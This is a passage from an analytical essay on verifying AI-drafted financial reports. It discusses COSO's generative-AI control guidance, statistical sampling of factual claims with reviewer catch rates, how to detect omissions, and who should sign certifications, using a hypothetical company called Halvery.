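American companies have more detailed advice from a private body, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which five accounting, finance and auditing associations fund. Companies most commonly use COSO's 2013 framework to assess internal control over financial reporting, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (February 2026) applies that framework to AI systems that generate text, figures and code.

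COSO advises treating the system's output as claims that need validation, instead of accepting it as fact by default, and checking more where the risk is greater. The methods it lists for human review range from redoing the AI's work in full to "risk-based sampling of exceptions". COSO does not tie either method to a particular level of risk, but sampling would make little sense for the figures that matter most.

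COSO presumably uses "exceptions" to mean outputs that a person or a program has flagged as unusual, not the doubts that a sub-certifier reports. Sampling only flagged outputs would be a weak check because, as COSO warns, generative AI can be confidently wrong, and a confident mistake may never be flagged. COSO also suggests that people review a sample of ordinary transactions, which is safer because any item can be selected.

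COSO also defines what it means for a company to rely on AI. Suppose a system at Halvery matches journal entries to invoices. Halvery relies on the AI if the controller approves the entries after looking only at the system's matches, but not if the controller redoes the matching for all the entries or a sample and documents the review. The software is the same in both cases, so a company can't tell whether it relies on AI from a list of the programs it has bought, without knowing what its reviewers do.

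When a company relies on AI, COSO asks it to record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, show how it resolved any problems, and keep the evidence. COSO also suggests keeping reviewers' sign-offs. Records like these would have shown where the low estimate of Halvery's freight bills came from.

Some of COSO's other suggestions take little effort, such as naming an owner for every AI tool, separating the people who configure a system from those who approve its output, and recording the contrary evidence when reviewers disagree. COSO also suggests comparing the output of "independent" AI models, but this check is weaker than it sounds because different models often make the same mistakes.

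COSO's document is guidance, and COSO reports no test of whether companies that follow it make fewer errors. Deloitte thinks the guidance works best as an addition to the 2013 framework, not as a prescriptive rulebook. That is sensible, but two companies could then both claim to follow COSO while one checks far more than the other.

### A certificate with numbers in it

Suppose an AI system drafts a long section of Halvery's annual report containing 2,000 claims that someone could check against a source. The reviewer checks 150 of them, chosen at random, and finds no errors. To see what that is worth, suppose that a share p of all the claims is wrong. The chance of finding no errors in 150 is

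(1 − p)¹⁵⁰

The chance of a clean sample falls to 5% when about 2% of the claims are wrong, so 2% is the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. The rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives the same answer. In a draft of 2,000 claims, 2% is 40 errors.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only a share c of them, the limit becomes

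3 / (150 × c)

With c at 70%, the limit rises to about 2.9%, or 57 claims. The table shows how many errors could remain in the draft after a clean sample:

| Claims checked | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 40 | 57 | 133 |
| 300 | 20 | 29 | 67 |
| 600 | 10 | 14 | 33 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be far lower. The limits are slightly too high when the sample is a large part of the draft. A careful reviewer who checks 150 claims gives more assurance than a hasty one who checks 300.

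A company can estimate the catch rate by planting errors in a copy of an old draft and counting how many the reviewer finds. Song tested AI reviewers this way. The estimate will be rough, because a reviewer who finds 14 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 46% to 88%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

Halvery's reviewer could then sign something like this:

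> The corporate controller's office chose 150 of the 2,000 factual claims in this draft at random. I compared them with the ledger, the contracts and our correspondence and found no errors. In a test last quarter, I found 14 of 20 planted errors. I did not check the forecasts.

This is more useful to a finance chief than a general statement of accuracy. If up to 57 errors is too many for this part of the report, Halvery can check more claims before anyone signs.

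The calculation works only if the reviewer reports the first sample honestly. Suppose 2% of the claims are wrong, and the reviewer corrects the errors in each failed sample and then draws another 150 claims. Each sample has about a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance of getting at least one clean sample in five is about 22%. The form should therefore give the results of every sample.

One error in a sample of 150 claims suggests about 13 in the whole draft, with an upper limit of about 63. Signing after correcting only that one error would repeat the lawyers' mistake in *Lacey*.

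### Errors that a clean sample misses

A low error rate doesn't rule out a disastrous error. If only one of the 2,000 claims is wrong, but it overstates Halvery's cash by $50 million, a random sample of 150 has a 7.5% chance of including it. The reviewer should therefore check every claim that could cause serious damage if wrong, and sample only the rest. Someone has to decide which claims are that serious before seeing the results, and may decide wrongly.

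Errors also cluster by type of source. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team's AI system found contract clauses accurately in clean PDFs but did much worse on scanned faxes. Suppose 40 of Halvery's claims come from scanned contracts and half of those are wrong. A random sample of 150 from all the claims would have about a one in five chance of containing none of the 20 errors. But checking just ten of the 40 claims from scans would almost certainly turn up at least one. It is worth sampling each kind of source separately, especially any kind that is new to the system.

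Omissions are harder to catch because there is no sentence to check. In another of COSO's cases, a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, and the AI system stopped recording the monthly expense. Every entry it made could still have been correct. The distributor's right to return pumps was also missing from Halvery's ledger.

To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the contracts and emails and check whether the draft reflects them. By the same arithmetic, if the reviewer picks 50 of these documents at random and the draft deals properly with all of them, up to 6% of the documents could still contain something the draft wrongly leaves out. This method can't find a promise that someone made by phone and never wrote down, so the reviewer still has to ask people questions.

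Sampling also cannot show that the overall picture is fair. Each point in Tolstedt's explanation of slowing sales at Wells Fargo might have matched the records, but her choice of reasons was misleading. Somebody who knows the business has to read the whole passage and consider what else could explain the figures. That judgement has no error rate, so the certificate should name the person who made it.

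### Independent testing has the best evidence

Independent testing is the only design choice for the certification chain with substantial evidence behind it. Auditors who tested controls exposed many weaknesses that certifying officers had not disclosed. That evidence concerns accounting controls, so applying it to AI drafts is an inference. Auditors also missed a great deal, so adding a second tester does not guarantee that problems will be found.

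For AI-drafted work, the test could be small. Someone outside the department would draw the sample, so that the reviewer couldn't choose the easy claims. That person would then repeat perhaps 30 of the 150 checks without seeing the first results. If they find errors the reviewer missed, Halvery knows its assumed catch rate is too high. Another AI model could do part of this cheaply, but Song's results suggest it would miss many errors.

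A company could also use its own records to test whether reviewers are checking the drafts. Suppose earlier tests found that 1% of the claims in the drafts were wrong, and a reviewer checks 150 claims a quarter and catches 70% of the errors. The reviewer should find about one error a quarter, and the chance of finding none in a year is about 1.5%. If a reviewer submits four forms in a row that report no errors, the company has good reason to find out why.

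### Proposals for the chain itself

No experiment has compared different choices of who should sign for the AI's contribution. The employee who wrote the prompt knows what the system had to work with, the owner of the system knows its error rate and when the vendor last changed the model, and the head of the department knows the business. It would be sensible for each to sign only for what he or she knows. One person, such as the division's controller at Halvery, should also sign for the passage as a whole, because otherwise nobody may answer for it.

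Naming one person has some legal support. The PRA told Abarca that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and British banks have to write down who holds which ones. This makes it easier to find the responsible person afterwards, but it may not prevent errors. It may even have a drawback, since employees in Lowe and colleagues' experiment felt less responsible once a superior had signed. Having the reviewer sign for the checks before the manager sees the form might help, but that is untested.

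The evidence for having people certify specific checks is mostly indirect. TSB's board could not tell from Abarca's general paragraph how little evidence supported it, but the experiments on signatures and oaths did not test having people describe the work they had done. A list of checks could also backfire if people do only the checks on it.

Lawyers may object more strongly. The officers in *DeCarlo* benefited because the court treated their certifications as opinions, but "I compared 150 claims with their sources" is a statement of fact, which is easier to prove false. An investor's lawyer would also learn from the form that nobody had checked the other 1,850 claims. But those claims would be unchecked whether or not the form mentioned them, and under *Jensen* an officer needs a sufficient basis for signing. A record of a planned sample seems a better basis than a stack of identical general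 statements, although no court appears to have ruled on such a record.

The chain could also protect people who report exceptions. This too is a proposal, though there is evidence that companies often fared worse after admitting to weak controls. The form could offer two equally easy answers, "I certify" and "I cannot certify because", so that an employee with doubts doesn't have to refuse to sign. Every exception could also be copied to someone outside the signer's department, since a superior who wants a clean form could otherwise suppress it.

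AI drafting may make errors easier to report. An employee who reports a wrong figure is not accusing a colleague of writing it, though the report may embarrass whoever chose the system. Halvery could promise that nobody will suffer for reporting an error in a draft, and discipline only people who claim checks they did not make. It would also learn its error rate from the reports. According to The Paypers, the FCA already wants financial firms' incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. An important error that a reviewer catches before publication is such a near-miss.

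The cost depends on the length of the document. Suppose each check takes four minutes:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Check 150 random claims | 10 hours |
| Check the 60 claims that could do most damage | 4 hours |
| Start from 50 documents and look for omissions, at ten minutes each | about 8 hours |
| Read the whole draft for its overall picture | 3 hours |
| Repeat 30 checks independently | 2 hours |

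That is about 27 hours, compared with 133 hours to check every claim. If the AI system saved 60 hours of writing, Halvery still saves about 33 hours overall. If it saved only 20, the chain takes about 7 hours more than the drafting saved. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of the AI system, because an analyst's draft needs checking too and only the extra checking should be counted. All these times are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

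Sampling makes little sense for a short document with serious consequences. The brief in *Lacey* had 27 citations. At four minutes each, the lawyers could have checked them all in less than two hours.
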